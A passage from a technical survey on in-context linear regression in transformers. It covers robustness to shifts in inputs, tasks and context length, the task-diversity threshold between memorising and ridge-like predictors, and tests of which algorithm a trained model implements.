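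A change in the query's distribution alone is less harmful. If the context is long and its inputs have the pretraining covariance, the estimate of β is accurate in every direction, so it doesn't matter where the query lies. It can matter with a short context, because ridge regression and a layer with Γ = gI both predict zero for a query orthogonal to all the context inputs.

One possible remedy is to vary the covariance during pretraining. Zhang and colleagues prove that gradient flow still finds the best weights in that case, but a single layer must use the same matrix for every covariance. Suppose the variance h of each input coordinate is drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1. For very long contexts, the best Γ is then E[h²]/E[h³] = 1/3 times the identity, and the prediction for a given query and task, averaged over covariances, is one third of the right answer. The remaining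 error is E[h(1 − h/3)²] = 1/3 of the signal variance, even with unlimited pretraining and unlimited context.

### Correcting the attention temperature

Part of the damage from a new input scale or a new context length can be undone at inference without changing the weights. The attention temperature τ divides the attention scores before the softmax. When the scores are small, dividing them by τ has the same effect as dividing Γ by τ. Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift*, derive the best value for an approximate softmax that keeps the normalisation. If the inputs at inference have covariance aI, the coefficients variance b and the noise variance σ², their formula is

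τ = (a + (ad + σ²/b)/M) · tr(ΓᵀΓ)/tr(Γ).

In the running example, the last factor is g_N. The required temperature rises with input variance and noise, though the effect of noise fades as the context grows. Replacing d with d + 1 makes no difference in high dimension, and the formula then reduces to τ = g_N/g_M when only the context length changes. A layer pretrained at length 20 and used at 200 needs τ ≈ 0.64, which lowers its risk from 0.186 to 0.063. For a layer pretrained at 200 and used at 20, τ ≈ 1.57 lowers the risk from 0.596 to 0.403.

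The correction restores the performance of the best single layer, which is still worse than ridge regression. When the input variance doubles, setting τ ≈ 2 reduces the lost share of the signal from 98 to 5.8 per cent, compared with 0.7 per cent for ridge regression. Demir and Doğan claim that their model emulates the Bayes-optimal linear model when there is no shift. But their weights contain the inverse of an average covariance, so the emulation is accurate only when the context is much longer than d or the labels are very noisy.

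A single temperature also cannot fully correct a change in the shape of the covariance. Suppose half of the input variances rise to 1.5 and the other half fall to 0.5. With infinitely long contexts, a layer with Γ = I loses 25 per cent of the signal variance, and the best temperature reduces this loss only to 11 per cent.

In simulations with d = 50, the formula brought the error back close to that of the Bayes predictor after a covariance shift. Demir and Doğan also tested the language model Llama2-7B on science questions, with wrong but relevant answers in some of the examples. They replaced the formula with a rule of thumb, the ratio of the variance of the attention scores to their mean. Adjusting the temperature improved accuracy, and the best temperature rose with the share of wrong answers. This rise agrees with the theory, although wrong answers are only loosely comparable to Gaussian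 label noise.

### A bound for any change in the inputs

Theorem 3.4 of Wakayama and Suzuki covers every change in the input distribution, including changes of shape. Let P and Q be the distributions of prompts in pretraining and at inference. For any weights, the Bayes gap changes by at most

|gap_Q − gap_P| ≤ (2(B_f + B)/N) Σₖ (L + Λ) Wₖ,

where k runs over context lengths from 1 to N. B_f and B bound the model's predictions and the task functions. L measures how fast the Bayes predictor can change when the prompt changes, and Λ does the same for the model. Wₖ is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of k-example prompts, the smallest average distance over which one would have to move prompts from P to turn them into prompts from Q.

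The gap is the average of (f − m)², where f is the model and m is the Bayes predictor. Moving a prompt by a small distance changes f − m by at most (L + Λ) times that distance, and squaring multiplies the change by at most 2(B_f + B). The argument requires m to be the same function under P and Q. This is true if only the inputs change, because they carry no information about the task. A new task or noise distribution would change m, so the theorem excludes both. It also excludes contexts longer than N and requires bounded inputs.

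The posterior variance can also change, though it depends only on the new inputs, not on the weights. In the running example, doubling the input variance raises the posterior variance for 20 examples from 0.175 to about 0.204.

The bound is weak as a numerical estimate. If predictions and task functions are capped at 3, which is three standard deviations of the signal, and L + Λ is only 1, then a 1 per cent rise in the input variance gives a bound of about 0.37. This is more than seven times the layer's original gap at 200 examples. Doubling the variance gives a bound of about 31, close to 36, the largest possible squared difference between two such predictors. The theorem is more useful as a guarantee of continuity, since a small change in the inputs cannot cause a sudden failure if Λ is moderate. Wakayama and Suzuki suggest limiting Λ through the norms of the weight matrices.

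### Tasks with a different covariance

Zhang and colleagues say that the layer easily tolerates changes in the task. Their error formula holds for any fixed β and even for nonlinear labels, where the layer approaches the best linear predictor as both context lengths grow. But the layer tolerates such changes less well than ridge regression does. Suppose β has length 5 in the running example, where the typical length is 1. With 200 examples in both pretraining and inference, the layer's risk rises from 0.063 to about 1.32, because its error is nearly proportional to the squared length of β. Ridge regression with the old penalty has a risk of about 0.017, hardly more than before.

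The directions of the coefficients matter too. In pretraining, let the coefficients have covariance C with eigenvalues c₁, …, c_d, and let H = I. With unlimited prompts and tasks in high dimension, the layer returns the fraction cⱼ/(cⱼ + s) of the coefficient in direction j, where s = (σ² + tr C)/N. It shrinks directions that varied little in pretraining more strongly. If the new tasks have variances c′ⱼ in the same directions, the lost signal is

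Σⱼ c′ⱼ (s/(cⱼ + s))².

This is the simplest case of the alignment measure in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*. The general measure is the trace of C_test𝒦, where C_test is the covariance of the new tasks. For more than d² prompts,

𝒦 = qF(s) − s²F′(s).

Here F(s) is the high-dimensional approximation to (R + sI)⁻¹, R is the covariance of the K tasks used in pretraining, F′ is the derivative of F with respect to s, and q reflects the pretraining error. The rest of the risk depends on the new tasks only through their total variance.

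For a concrete case, give five of the ten coefficients a variance of 0.18 in pretraining and the other five 0.02, which keeps the signal variance at 1. The exact risks, with equal context lengths in pretraining and inference, are:

| New tasks | 20 examples | 200 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Same covariance as in pretraining | 0.332 | 0.058 |
| Strong and weak directions exchanged | 0.712 | 0.102 |

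A layer pretrained on equal variances would have a risk of 0.403 with 20 examples in either row. Specialising therefore lowers the risk by 0.07 if the tasks stay the same and raises it by 0.31 if they are reversed. New tasks confined to the five strong directions have a risk of 0.284, which is lower than the risk on the pretraining tasks. In general, for a given C and total variance, and with more than d² prompts, the easiest new tasks vary only along the eigenvector of C with the largest eigenvalue.

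The same paper tested the measure outside the linear model by training a two-layer softmax transformer with MLPs, using d = 20 and 40 examples. The task variances in pretraining fell as i^(−0.9). The new tasks had steeper or flatter spectra, or varied in only some of the directions. The rank correlation between the alignment measure and the transformer's error was 0.99. Two simpler measures, F alone and the plain inverse of C, reached 0.98 and 0.96, while centred kernel alignment, a standard similarity score for matrices, reached only 0.39. These results strongly support the idea that error grows when new tasks rely on directions that were weak in pretraining, but they barely distinguish the full formula from the inverse of C. The experiment also tested only new covariances that shared their eigenvectors with the pretraining covariance.

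With unlimited pretraining and equal context lengths, the best pretraining distribution is the test distribution, since Γ then minimises exactly the test risk. But when there are few distinct pretraining tasks, *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* finds that pretraining on a spectrum steeper than the test spectrum can lower the error, because the layer learns a few important directions well instead of many badly. The advantage shrinks as the number of tasks K grows, and too steep a spectrum leaves out directions that matter at test time. Adding pretraining tasks can even increase the error if the test relies on directions that were weak in pretraining.

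### Tasks outside the pretraining distribution

Task shift is extreme when a prompt's coefficient vector could never have occurred in pretraining. In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) draw each pretraining prompt's task from one of two orthogonal subspaces, then test on subspaces that lie between the two, at an angle θ to the first. In the limit of long contexts, the best linear layer has no error beyond the label noise at any θ. The same holds for more than two subspaces.

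The best linear layer depends only on the average of ββᵀ, which is the same for the mixture as for a single Gaussian on the combined span. The best layer is therefore the same for both, even though the mixture contains no β between the two subspaces. A Bayes predictor for exactly this mixture would settle on one subspace and lose the part of β that lies in the other. The linear layer generalises better to a β with parts in both subspaces because it does not match this predictor, which is optimal for the pretraining mixture.

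GPT-2 models also reached almost zero error at all angles when the context was long enough. This doesn't prove that the models ignore the mixture, because Kwon and colleagues add a small variance in every direction to each subspace, which would let a Bayes predictor recover β too, given enough examples.

If the new subspace is at an angle θ to the whole span, the layer can never recover a share sin²θ of the signal, which is half of it at 45 degrees. The GPT-2 error levelled off at the same values. This limit comes from the pretraining tasks, although Kwon and colleagues call it a fundamental limitation of in-context learning. A layer pretrained on coefficients that vary in all directions has no such error floor when both context lengths grow.

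A wider pretraining distribution helps with unusual tasks but requires more of them. Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, study this trade-off through the tails of the prior π. They bound how far the posterior is, on average, from the true task β* after M examples by a term proportional to

log(1/π(β*))/M,

plus a remainder of order (log M)/M that depends little on the prior. For a single coefficient ten standard deviations from zero, log(1/π) is about 51 under a Gaussian prior but only 9.7 under a Student t prior with three degrees of freedom and the same variance. The bound overstates the cost for ridge regression in long contexts, where the error from shrinking an unusual β falls as 1/M².

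The transformers behaved as the theory suggests. With 64 examples and an unlimited supply of linear regression tasks, models pretrained on Gaussian coefficients did best on slightly shifted tasks, while models pretrained on heavier-tailed coefficients did better on strongly shifted ones. The advantage of heavy tails disappeared when there were few pretraining tasks. Ridge regression is not the Bayes predictor for a Student t prior, so a model that learned such a prior well should deviate from ridge regression.

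*Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion for nonlinear tasks of varying smoothness. It proves that pretrained transformers can achieve the best rate for each new task's difficulty while remaining robust to a shift away from the pretraining prior. In its experiment, the error curves with and without the shift stay close.

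### How each shift changes the error curve

A plot of error against context length can help tell these shifts apart. The table lists errors at several context lengths, as shares of the signal variance, for linear layers pretrained on 200 examples. The first five rows use the layer from the running example. The sixth uses the layer pretrained on strong and weak directions, and the last two use a layer whose pretraining tasks vary in only five of the ten dimensions.

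| Change at inference | M = 20 | M = 200 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| None except the length | 0.596 | 0.063 | 0.004 |
| Input variance doubled | 2.91 | 0.978 | 0.763 |
| Input variance halved | 0.458 | 0.300 | 0.283 |
| Noise variance four times as large | 0.925 | 0.096 | 0.004 |
| Coefficients twice as large | 0.514 | 0.055 | 0.004 |
| Strong and weak task directions exchanged | 0.552 | 0.102 | 0.052 |
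| Five-dimensional tasks, no change | 0.339 | 0.035 | 0.001 |
| Five-dimensional tasks, at 45 degrees to the old ones | 0.815 | 0.532 | 0.501 |

More noise makes the error curve start higher and fall later, but it ends at the same level. The curve flattens at a higher level if the input covariance is new or if the task direction was weak or missing in pretraining. Halving the input variance lowers the error at 20 examples, so a test at one short prompt length could miss the higher final error. The error of ridge regression with the running example's penalty of 2.5 would tend to zero in every row.

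Zhang and colleagues also trained larger transformers, GPT-2 models with d = 20, on contexts of 40, 70 or 100 examples. The error rose sharply once the context exceeded the pretraining length, whereas the linear theory predicts a plateau. The researchers suspect the positional encodings, learned vectors that mark each token's place in the sequence, because those for later positions still had their random starting values. Another group's models did better on long contexts when they had no positional encodings.

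The same experiment also varied the input covariance. Models pretrained with H = I still worked on random covariances of average size 1 but failed when the variances were four or nine times larger. Pretraining on random covariances helped, although it could not help a single linear layer. At nine times the variance, models pretrained this way still did not match least squares.

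## When the pretraining tasks are few and can be memorised

A model pretrained on prompts that reuse a fixed pool of K coefficient vectors can do badly on new tasks, even when the inputs, the noise and the context length stay the same. With such a pool, ridge regression no longer has the lowest pretraining loss, because a predictor that stores the pool can infer which of the K vectors probably produced the context.

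### The memorising predictor

If pretraining uses the vectors β₁, …, β_K equally often, the Bayes predictor for the pool estimates β by

β̂_mem = Σₖ pₖβₖ,  pₖ = exp(−‖y − Xβₖ‖²/2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖y − Xβⱼ‖²/2σ²).

The memorising predictor is the posterior mean under a prior supported on the K pretraining tasks. For fresh Gaussian tasks, the Bayes predictor is still ridge regression, β̂ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy. This is also a posterior mean under the same noise model, and differs only in its prior, which is Gaussian.

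A pool of two tasks in one dimension, with slopes 1 and −1, shows the difference. When we expand the squares, Σx² and Σy² cancel, and the ratio of the two weights is exp(2Σxy/σ²). The estimate p₁ − p₂ is then

β̂_mem = tanh(Σxy/σ²).

This pool has mean 0 and variance 1, like a Gaussian prior with ψ² = 1. With σ² = 2, the context from the earlier one-dimensional example gives:

| Examples used | Σxy | Memorising slope | Ridge slope |
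|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 2) | 2 | 0.762 | 0.667 |
| and (2, 3) | 8 | 0.9993 | 1.143 |
| and (−1, −1) | 9 | 0.9998 | 1.125 |

If the true slope is 1, the memorising predictor is almost exact after two examples. For a fresh task with slope 1.5, ridge regression's estimate approaches 1.5 as the context grows, but the memorising predictor's stays at 1. Averaged over fresh Gaussian tasks, the memorising predictor's squared slope error in long contexts is 2 − 2√(2/π) ≈ 0.40, while ridge regression's falls to zero.

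### Why one linear attention layer cannot memorise

A linear attention layer computes a slope that is a fixed multiple of Σxy, so doubling every label doubles the slope. The memorising slope instead stays between −1 and 1, because tanh levels off. The best multiple depends on the pool only through the average of β², which is 1 for both this pool and the Gaussian prior. With three examples, the best multiple is 1/7 in both cases. A layer pretrained on these two tasks is therefore identical to one pretrained on unlimited Gaussian tasks, and works equally well on fresh Gaussian tasks.

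Freeing more of the layer's weights does not help. Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, write out the prediction for noiseless labels as

ŷ = βᵀA(W₁₁ + βW₂₁)x,

where A is the sample covariance of the context and W₁₁ and W₂₁ are blocks of the learned weights. This is at most quadratic in β, and the quadratic part is the same for β and −β, so it cannot tell the two tasks apart. The exponential weights pₖ require arbitrarily high powers of the labels.

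A linear layer can still overfit the labels of a finite set of prompts, but that is a different kind of memorisation. The transition Lu and colleagues found at K = d is also different, because it depends on whether the task pool covers every direction.

### The task-diversity threshold

Transformers with several softmax layers can approximate either predictor. Raventós and colleagues tested which one they learn, with d = 8, N = 16, σ² = 0.25 and pools of up to 2²⁰ (about a million) tasks. Their main model had the GPT-2 architecture with 8 layers, and a standard run used 128 million prompts.

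With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer matched the memorising predictor, so it did well on tasks from the pool and badly on new ones. As the pool grew, its predictions moved gradually towards ridge regression, though much faster than the memorising predictor's. At 2¹⁵ (32,768) tasks, it was about as accurate as ridge regression on new tasks, even on vectors halfway between two members of the pool.

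The task-diversity threshold is the pool size at which the effect of additional training reverses. Raventós and colleagues doubled and quadrupled the batch size while keeping the pool fixed. The extra prompts moved the transformer away from ridge regression when the pool was below the threshold, which lay between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks, and closer to it when the pool was above. Doubling the number of training steps gave the same threshold.

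Raventós and colleagues called the behaviour above the threshold non-Bayesian because the transformer's predictions differ from those of the Bayes predictor for its own pretraining distribution, even though the Bayes predictor has a lower pretraining loss. Bounds that assume training finds the lowest pretraining loss therefore cannot explain why a transformer pretrained on 2¹⁵ tasks makes predictions close to those of ridge regression.

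The threshold depends on the model and the problem. It was between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks for a 4-layer model, and making that model wider or deeper raised it. Stronger weight decay lowered it but also made the predictions worse. When d doubled from 8 to 16 and then to 32, with N = 2d and the same signal-to-noise ratio, the threshold only roughly doubled each time, from about 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁵ and then 2¹⁶, whereas the memorising predictor would need a pool of tasks that grows exponentially with d to stay close to ridge regression.

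Too little training might explain the behaviour of the models above the threshold, so Raventós and colleagues trained the 4-layer model for 2 million steps. For pools of up to K = 2¹⁰ tasks, the distance to ridge regression reached a minimum and then rose, and the time of the minimum grew as K^0.47. For larger pools, the distance was still falling at the end of training, after the time at which this law predicted the minimum.

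They also tested whether the transformer only memorises the pool imprecisely, by replacing each pool vector in the memorising predictor with a narrow Gaussian distribution centred on it. Even with the best width, this predictor did worse on fresh tasks than the transformer.

### Ridge-like behaviour that fades

Below the threshold, the same model can resemble ridge regression early in training and the memorising predictor later. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, call this transient ridge and credit Panwar and colleagues (2024) with observing it first. Carroll and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with d = 8, N = 16 and σ² = 0.125 on pools of 1 to 2¹⁵ tasks. For pools of intermediate size, the loss on fresh tasks fell and then rose.

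Each pool of pretraining tasks contained all the smaller ones, so every model could be compared on one shared task throughout training. A principal component analysis of the models' predictions found a direction correlated with the difference between ridge regression and the memorising predictor, although the analysis used neither predictor's formula. For pools of intermediate size, the predictions curved towards ridge regression as they moved towards the memorising predictor. The first two components captured only 27.5 per cent of the variance, so the two predictors do not account for everything that changes during training.

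Carroll and colleagues explain the fading by a trade-off between loss and complexity. In the Bayesian theory they draw on, the favoured solution after n training samples is roughly the one that minimises n times its loss plus its complexity times log n. Complexity matters most early on, which favours ridge regression, but loss matters more as n grows, so memorising is eventually favoured. They measure complexity with the local learning coefficient, which is lower when more of the weight settings near the trained network have almost the same loss. Their estimates of this coefficient supported the explanation.

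Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turn a similar trade-off into a numerical prediction. After t training steps, they model the transformer's output as

s(η) · (memorising prediction) + (1 − s(η)) · (ridge prediction),  s(η) = 1/(1 + e^(−η)),

η = γt^(1−α) ΔL − log 2 · (C_mem^β − C_ridge^β).

Here ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the pool, and the exponent β is a number, not a task vector. C_mem and C_ridge are the lengths in bits of the shortest programs for the two predictors. Nobody can compute these lengths exactly, so Wurgaft and colleagues compress each predictor's code and stored data and use the smallest compressed size. The memorising program has to store Kd numbers (262,144 for d = 8 and K = 2¹⁵), whereas the ridge program does not grow with the pool.

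They fitted α, β and γ to the outputs of transformers at many checkpoints, using three parameters for 11 training runs. Across their linear regression settings, the formula explained on average 97 per cent of the variance in the transformers' predictions. Wider networks memorised more and had a smaller fitted complexity penalty.

Setting η = 0 gives the time at which the memorising predictor takes over:

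t* = [log 2 · (C_mem^β − C_ridge^β) / (γΔL)]^(1/(1−α)).

As K grows, the memorising program gets longer and its advantage ΔL shrinks. Both changes delay the takeover, and the exponent amplifies the delay. With α = 1/2, doubling the ratio in the brackets would quadruple t*.

Wurgaft and colleagues tested this on a simpler problem, predicting the colour of the next ball from one of K urns. The time the memorising predictor needed to take over grew faster than K, and for the two largest pools, of 256 and 512 urns, it was even longer than the formula predicted. Even with many urns, the transformer slowly moved towards the memorising predictor, which contradicts the claim that training above the threshold only brings the transformer closer to the generalising one. Raventós and colleagues found an exponent of 0.47, but it describes when the distance to ridge regression is smallest, not when the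 memorising predictor takes over, so it does not contradict the faster growth in takeover time.

Wurgaft and colleagues also reject the label "non-Bayesian". Ridge regression is the Bayes predictor for the distribution the pool came from, and a learner that prefers simple predictors can rationally choose it while evidence for the pool is still weak.

### Ridge regression as an underfitted memorising predictor

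Both accounts treat ridge regression and the memorising predictor as competing solutions. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, argue instead that ridge regression is approximately the memorising predictor without its most complicated parts, so a model that generalises to fresh tasks is, in that sense, underfitting.

The argument uses cumulants, which describe the shape of a distribution. The first is the mean, the second is the covariance, the third measures skewness, and the fourth compares the tails with those of a Gaussian. For one variable with mean zero, the fourth cumulant is E[β⁴] − 3(E[β²])², which is −2 for the two-task pool. All cumulants beyond the second are zero for a Gaussian and small for a pool of K random draws, with entries of order 1/√K. If we replace the pool with a Gaussian of the same mean and covariance, the memorising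 predictor becomes ridge regression with the pool's mean and covariance in place of the prior's.

To find out when a model learns each part, Turnbull and Simon study kernel regression. This method treats a whole prompt as one long vector and predicts from its similarity to the training prompts. The similarity function is fixed, so the method learns no features. It learns the memorising predictor one polynomial degree at a time, and the even degrees contribute nothing:

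| Degree in the prompt's entries | Main part of the prediction | New information about the pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Query times the average task | Mean |
| 3 | Query times Σ yᵢxᵢ | Covariance |
| 5 | Query times products of two such sums | Third cumulant |
| 7 | Query times products of three such sums | Fourth cumulant |

The error on fresh tasks is usually lowest after the model has learned degree 3 and rises as it learns the higher degrees. Turnbull and Simon observed the full sequence in a random features model, a two-layer network with a frozen first layer, using d = 4, N = 5 and K = 8. The fresh-task error dropped between about 10⁵ and 10⁶ prompts and started to rise after about 10⁷.

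Learning without features is inefficient. In the running example, Γ has only 100 entries, but learning the degree-3 part takes roughly N²d²/2 prompts, which is 20,000 for N = 20 and 2 million for N = 200.

For a symmetric pool with covariance ψ²I, the degree-3 predictor multiplies Xᵀy by 1/(N + d + 1 + λ), as the best linear attention layer does, so it has the same gap to ridge regression.

Because the degree-3 part uses only the mean and covariance of the tasks, a very small pool can be enough for the model to generalise. Turnbull and Simon trained a random features model on 4 tasks in 3 dimensions, with 96 examples per context. They chose tasks with mean zero and equal variance in every direction, which makes them the corners of a regular tetrahedron. The model began to generalise after about a million prompts and had not started to memorise after almost a billion. The formula for Γ* gives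 an error of about 4 per cent of the signal variance at this stage, compared with 0.2 per cent for ridge regression. This was a single run with a carefully chosen pool, and four random tasks would usually have unequal variance across directions.

### Removing the fourth cumulant

Transformers learn features, so the kernel theory does not apply to them directly. Turnbull and Simon tested its main prediction on 12-layer GPT-2-style transformers with d = 8, N = 16, σ² = 0.25 and K = 256. They adjusted every pool to have mean zero and covariance I. They made two of the pools symmetric, so that each task β came with its opposite −β. This removes all odd cumulants, so the fourth is the lowest-order cumulant that a model could use to memorise.

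| Pool of 256 tasks | Size of the fourth cumulant | Behaviour over 300,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian draws | 5.2 to 5.7 | Approaches ridge regression, then memorises |
| Symmetric, fourth cumulant cut to 30 per cent | 2.39 | Approaches ridge regression, then memorises later |
| Symmetric, fourth cumulant removed | at most 0.002 | Approaches ridge regression and stays there |

Removing the fourth cumulant prevented memorisation for the whole run, which used 75,000 prompts per task. The theory predicts that the model would memorise the pool through higher cumulants in a longer run. The memorising predictors for the three pools had similar risks, so a weaker incentive to memorise does not explain the result.

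The two symmetric pools give the cleanest comparison, because the ordinary pool also has odd cumulants. The experiment supports ordering the theory by cumulants more than ordering it by degree. Transformers can come much closer to ridge regression than the degree-3 predictor does, so they must also learn higher-degree terms that depend only on the pool's mean and covariance.

This also explains why imprecise memory was a poor model of the transformers in the earlier experiment. Replacing each task with a small cloud keeps much of the pool's irregular shape, whereas fitting one Gaussian to the whole pool removes it.

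### What would separate the accounts

In all three explanations, transformers learn the ridge-like solution first because it is simpler, and memorise the task pool later because doing so fits the pool better. The explanations differ in what makes a solution simple. For Wurgaft and colleagues it is a short program, for Carroll and colleagues a property of the loss around the trained weights, and for Turnbull and Simon a low polynomial degree and few cumulants.

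The symmetric pools are evidence that program length is not the whole explanation. Both contain 128 tasks and their opposites, so they take about the same number of bits to store, and the memorising predictor gains about as much on each. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula would therefore predict similar takeover times, but only one model memorised its pool. Wurgaft and colleagues describe the link between program length and what is hard for a transformer as a crucial limitation. The local learning coefficient might still account for the difference, if memorising the pool without a fourth cumulant requires a more complex network. Measuring the coefficient on both pools would test this.

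The accounts also predict different outputs halfway through the transition. Wurgaft and colleagues predict a blend of two complete predictors. Under the kernel theory, the output is instead a single incomplete predictor, and in the two-task pool the first missing term is cubic in the labels. The blend's high accuracy has so far been measured on prompts with pool tasks, where the two predictors often agree, so prompts with fresh tasks would be a harder test.

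Longer training above the threshold would mainly test the claim of Raventós and colleagues. If a transformer pretrained on 2¹⁵ tasks eventually moved closer to the memorising predictor, the threshold would depend on training time. The absence of such a shift would not rule out the other accounts, because the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues allows the takeover time to be extremely long.

### Measuring risk on pool tasks and fresh tasks

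Anyone claiming that a model does ridge regression in context should measure its risk separately on pool tasks and on fresh tasks. In *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets*, Gu, Xu and Zdeborová (2026) call these the memorisation error and the generalisation error. Both use new inputs, and only the source of β differs. They compared two one-layer attention models on nonlinear tasks. The model with fixed features could achieve a lower memorisation error when the pool was small and pretraining was long enough, but the one with learned features typically reached a low error with fewer prompts. Comparing models only on pool tasks could therefore favour the model that does worse on new tasks.

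For linear tasks, we can compute the risks of ridge regression and the memorising predictor on the same prompts and use them as reference values. Wurgaft and colleagues used 500 prompts of each kind. The model's two risks, compared with those of ridge regression, then suggest the following:

| Risk on pool tasks | Risk on fresh tasks | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Higher | Too little training, or an architecture that cannot reach ridge regression |
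| About equal | About equal | Ridge-like predictions, at least for now |
| Lower | Higher | Partial or complete memorisation |

The advantage of memorising on pool tasks shows up mainly in short contexts, because both predictors do well in long ones. On fresh tasks, the predictors are easier to tell apart in long contexts, because the error of ridge regression tends to zero and that of the memorising predictor does not.

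Both risks should be measured at several points in training, because a high fresh-task risk at the end could mean either that the model never learned to generalise or that it did and then lost the ability. Only earlier checkpoints can show which happened. If the fresh-task risk has started to rise while the pool risk is still falling, an earlier checkpoint will be closer to ridge regression than the final model.

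## Testing which algorithm a trained transformer runs

A transformer can have nearly the same risk as ridge regression without computing (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy. The claim that it "learned ridge regression" can mean that it has the same error, makes the same predictions, or carries out the same computation. Equal predictions imply equal errors, but the reverse does not hold, and many different computations lead to the same predictions. The best-known tests date from 2022 and 2023, and researchers have since disagreed about how much they prove.

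### Matching error curves

The weakest test is to plot the model's error against the number of examples, next to the curve of a known algorithm. Garg and colleagues did this for a 12-layer GPT-2 model with d = 20 and noiseless labels. Least squares recovers β exactly from 20 examples. With 20 examples, the transformer's error was 0.02 of the signal variance, and with 40 it was 0.0006. The error with 40 examples rules out a single gradient step, because the best linear attention layer would have an error of 21/61 ≈ 0.34.

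Two models with the same error do not usually make the same predictions. In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained an LSTM, an older type of network that reads one token at a time, on the same problem. Its error was close to that of Newton's method after five iterations. But the LSTM fitted recent examples better than early ones, whereas Newton's method treats all examples alike.

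The Bayes predictor is an exception because, by the identity for the Bayes gap, a model that matches its error also matches its predictions on average. For noiseless Gaussian tasks the Bayes predictor is least squares, so Garg's curve is better evidence than it looks. The model's predictions can still differ greatly from the Bayes predictions on rare prompts. A mean squared distance of 0.0006 would allow a difference as large as a typical label on about one prompt in 1,700.

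### Matching predictions as the noise varies

When labels are noiseless, the correct ridge penalty is zero, so ridge regression can't be distinguished from least squares. Akyürek and colleagues therefore added noise and compared predictions using two measures. The first is the mean squared difference between the model's predictions and those of a reference algorithm. For the second, they keep the context fixed and fit a linear function to the model's predictions for many new queries. The fitted vector is the model's implicit estimate of β.

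Their main model had 16 layers and d = 8. Without noise, the normalised squared difference between its predictions and those of least squares was below 0.01 for almost any number of examples. This was true even with fewer than eight examples, when infinitely many weight vectors fit the labels and least squares chooses the shortest. With noise, the transformer's predictions best matched ridge regression with the Bayes penalty, σ²/ψ², for every combination of noise and prior variance they tried.

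This test is much more specific than an error curve, since only one penalty is right at each noise level. But any network with a low enough pretraining loss must pass it, whatever the network computes internally. Pretraining also sets the penalty. Garg and colleagues trained a model only on noiseless labels. When they gave it noisy ones, its error followed that of least squares, including a sharp peak near 20 examples that correctly tuned ridge regression does not have.

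Akyürek and colleagues also varied model size on noiseless data. One-layer models were closest to a single gradient step, though still a poor fit. Models with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more were closest to least squares. The Bayes penalty for these tasks is zero, so the shallow models shrank their estimates too much. A network with too few layers to finish solving least squares would give a similar result, because stopping early also acts like a penalty.

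### A prompt that separates the candidates

A small example shows how to choose a prompt on which the algorithms disagree. Take a model pretrained with d = 2, N = 4, H = I and ψ² = σ² = 1. The ridge penalty is then λ = 1, and the best linear attention layer has Γ* = 4/(4 + 2 + 1 + 1) = 1/2 times the identity. Give the model this context:

| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
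| Input | (2, 0.5) | (2, −0.5) | (1, 0.5) | (−1, 0.5) |
| Label | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The labels fit β = (1, 2) exactly. The inputs cover the first direction well and the second badly, since XᵀX is diagonal with entries 10 and 1, a spread that is normal for four Gaussian examples. With Xᵀy = (10, 2), each algorithm takes one line to compute:

| Algorithm | Estimate of β | Prediction for the query (1, −1) |
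|---|---|---|
| Least squares | (10/10, 2/1) = (1, 2) | −1 |
| Ridge regression | (10/11, 2/2) ≈ (0.91, 1) | −0.09 |
| One gradient step | (10/8, 2/8) = (1.25, 0.25) | 1 |

The query separates the three predictions because it subtracts the badly covered direction from the well covered one. A query along the first direction alone would give 1, 0.91 and 1.25, and an imperfect model's errors could easily make these hard to tell apart. Rotating all the inputs and the query by the same angle changes none of the three predictions, so we can repeat the test on many rotated copies and average the results.

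A prediction near −0.09 would still not prove that the model runs ridge regression. Seven steps of ordinary gradient descent on the squared loss, with a step size of 0.4 and no penalty, give −0.04. Changing the prompt separates the two:

| Algorithm | Original prompt | All inputs doubled, including the query | Every example given twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Ridge regression | −0.09 | −0.62 | −0.38 |
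| One gradient step | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Seven gradient steps, no penalty | −0.04 | about 2,200 | −0.04 |

Ridge regression counts the repeated examples as additional evidence, so it shrinks its estimate less. Gradient descent averages over the context, so repetition has no effect on it. When the inputs are doubled, its step size is too large and the iteration diverges. Both changes also take the prompt outside the pretraining distribution, so a model may fail on them for an unrelated reason, such as untrained positional encodings. If a model's predictions match the ridge column on all three prompts, they would be hard to explain unless the model is running ridge regression.

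### Matching sensitivities and weights

Von Oswald and colleagues compared a trained linear attention layer with one gradient step. Each task had ten noiseless examples with ten-dimensional inputs drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. They chose the step size by a search on 10,000 tasks. On another 10,000 tasks, they measured the distance between the two predictions and compared their sensitivities, which are the derivatives of the predictions with respect to the query x. For a prediction β̂ᵀx, the sensitivity is β̂.

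The cosine similarity between the layer's sensitivities and those of the gradient step was almost 1. Cosine similarity ignores length and is often high for different algorithms, so this value alone is limited evidence that the two match. In the worked prompt, ridge regression and least squares have a cosine similarity of 0.96, even though their predictions are −0.09 and −1. In the running example with 200 examples, the estimate from one gradient step has a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the true β, but its risk is nearly five times that of ridge regression. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore also reported the length of the difference between the two sets of sensitivities, which was close to zero.

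Three further checks make their case much stronger:

- They averaged the trained weights with the hand-set weights, after correcting for scale, and the averaged layer had the same loss as both.
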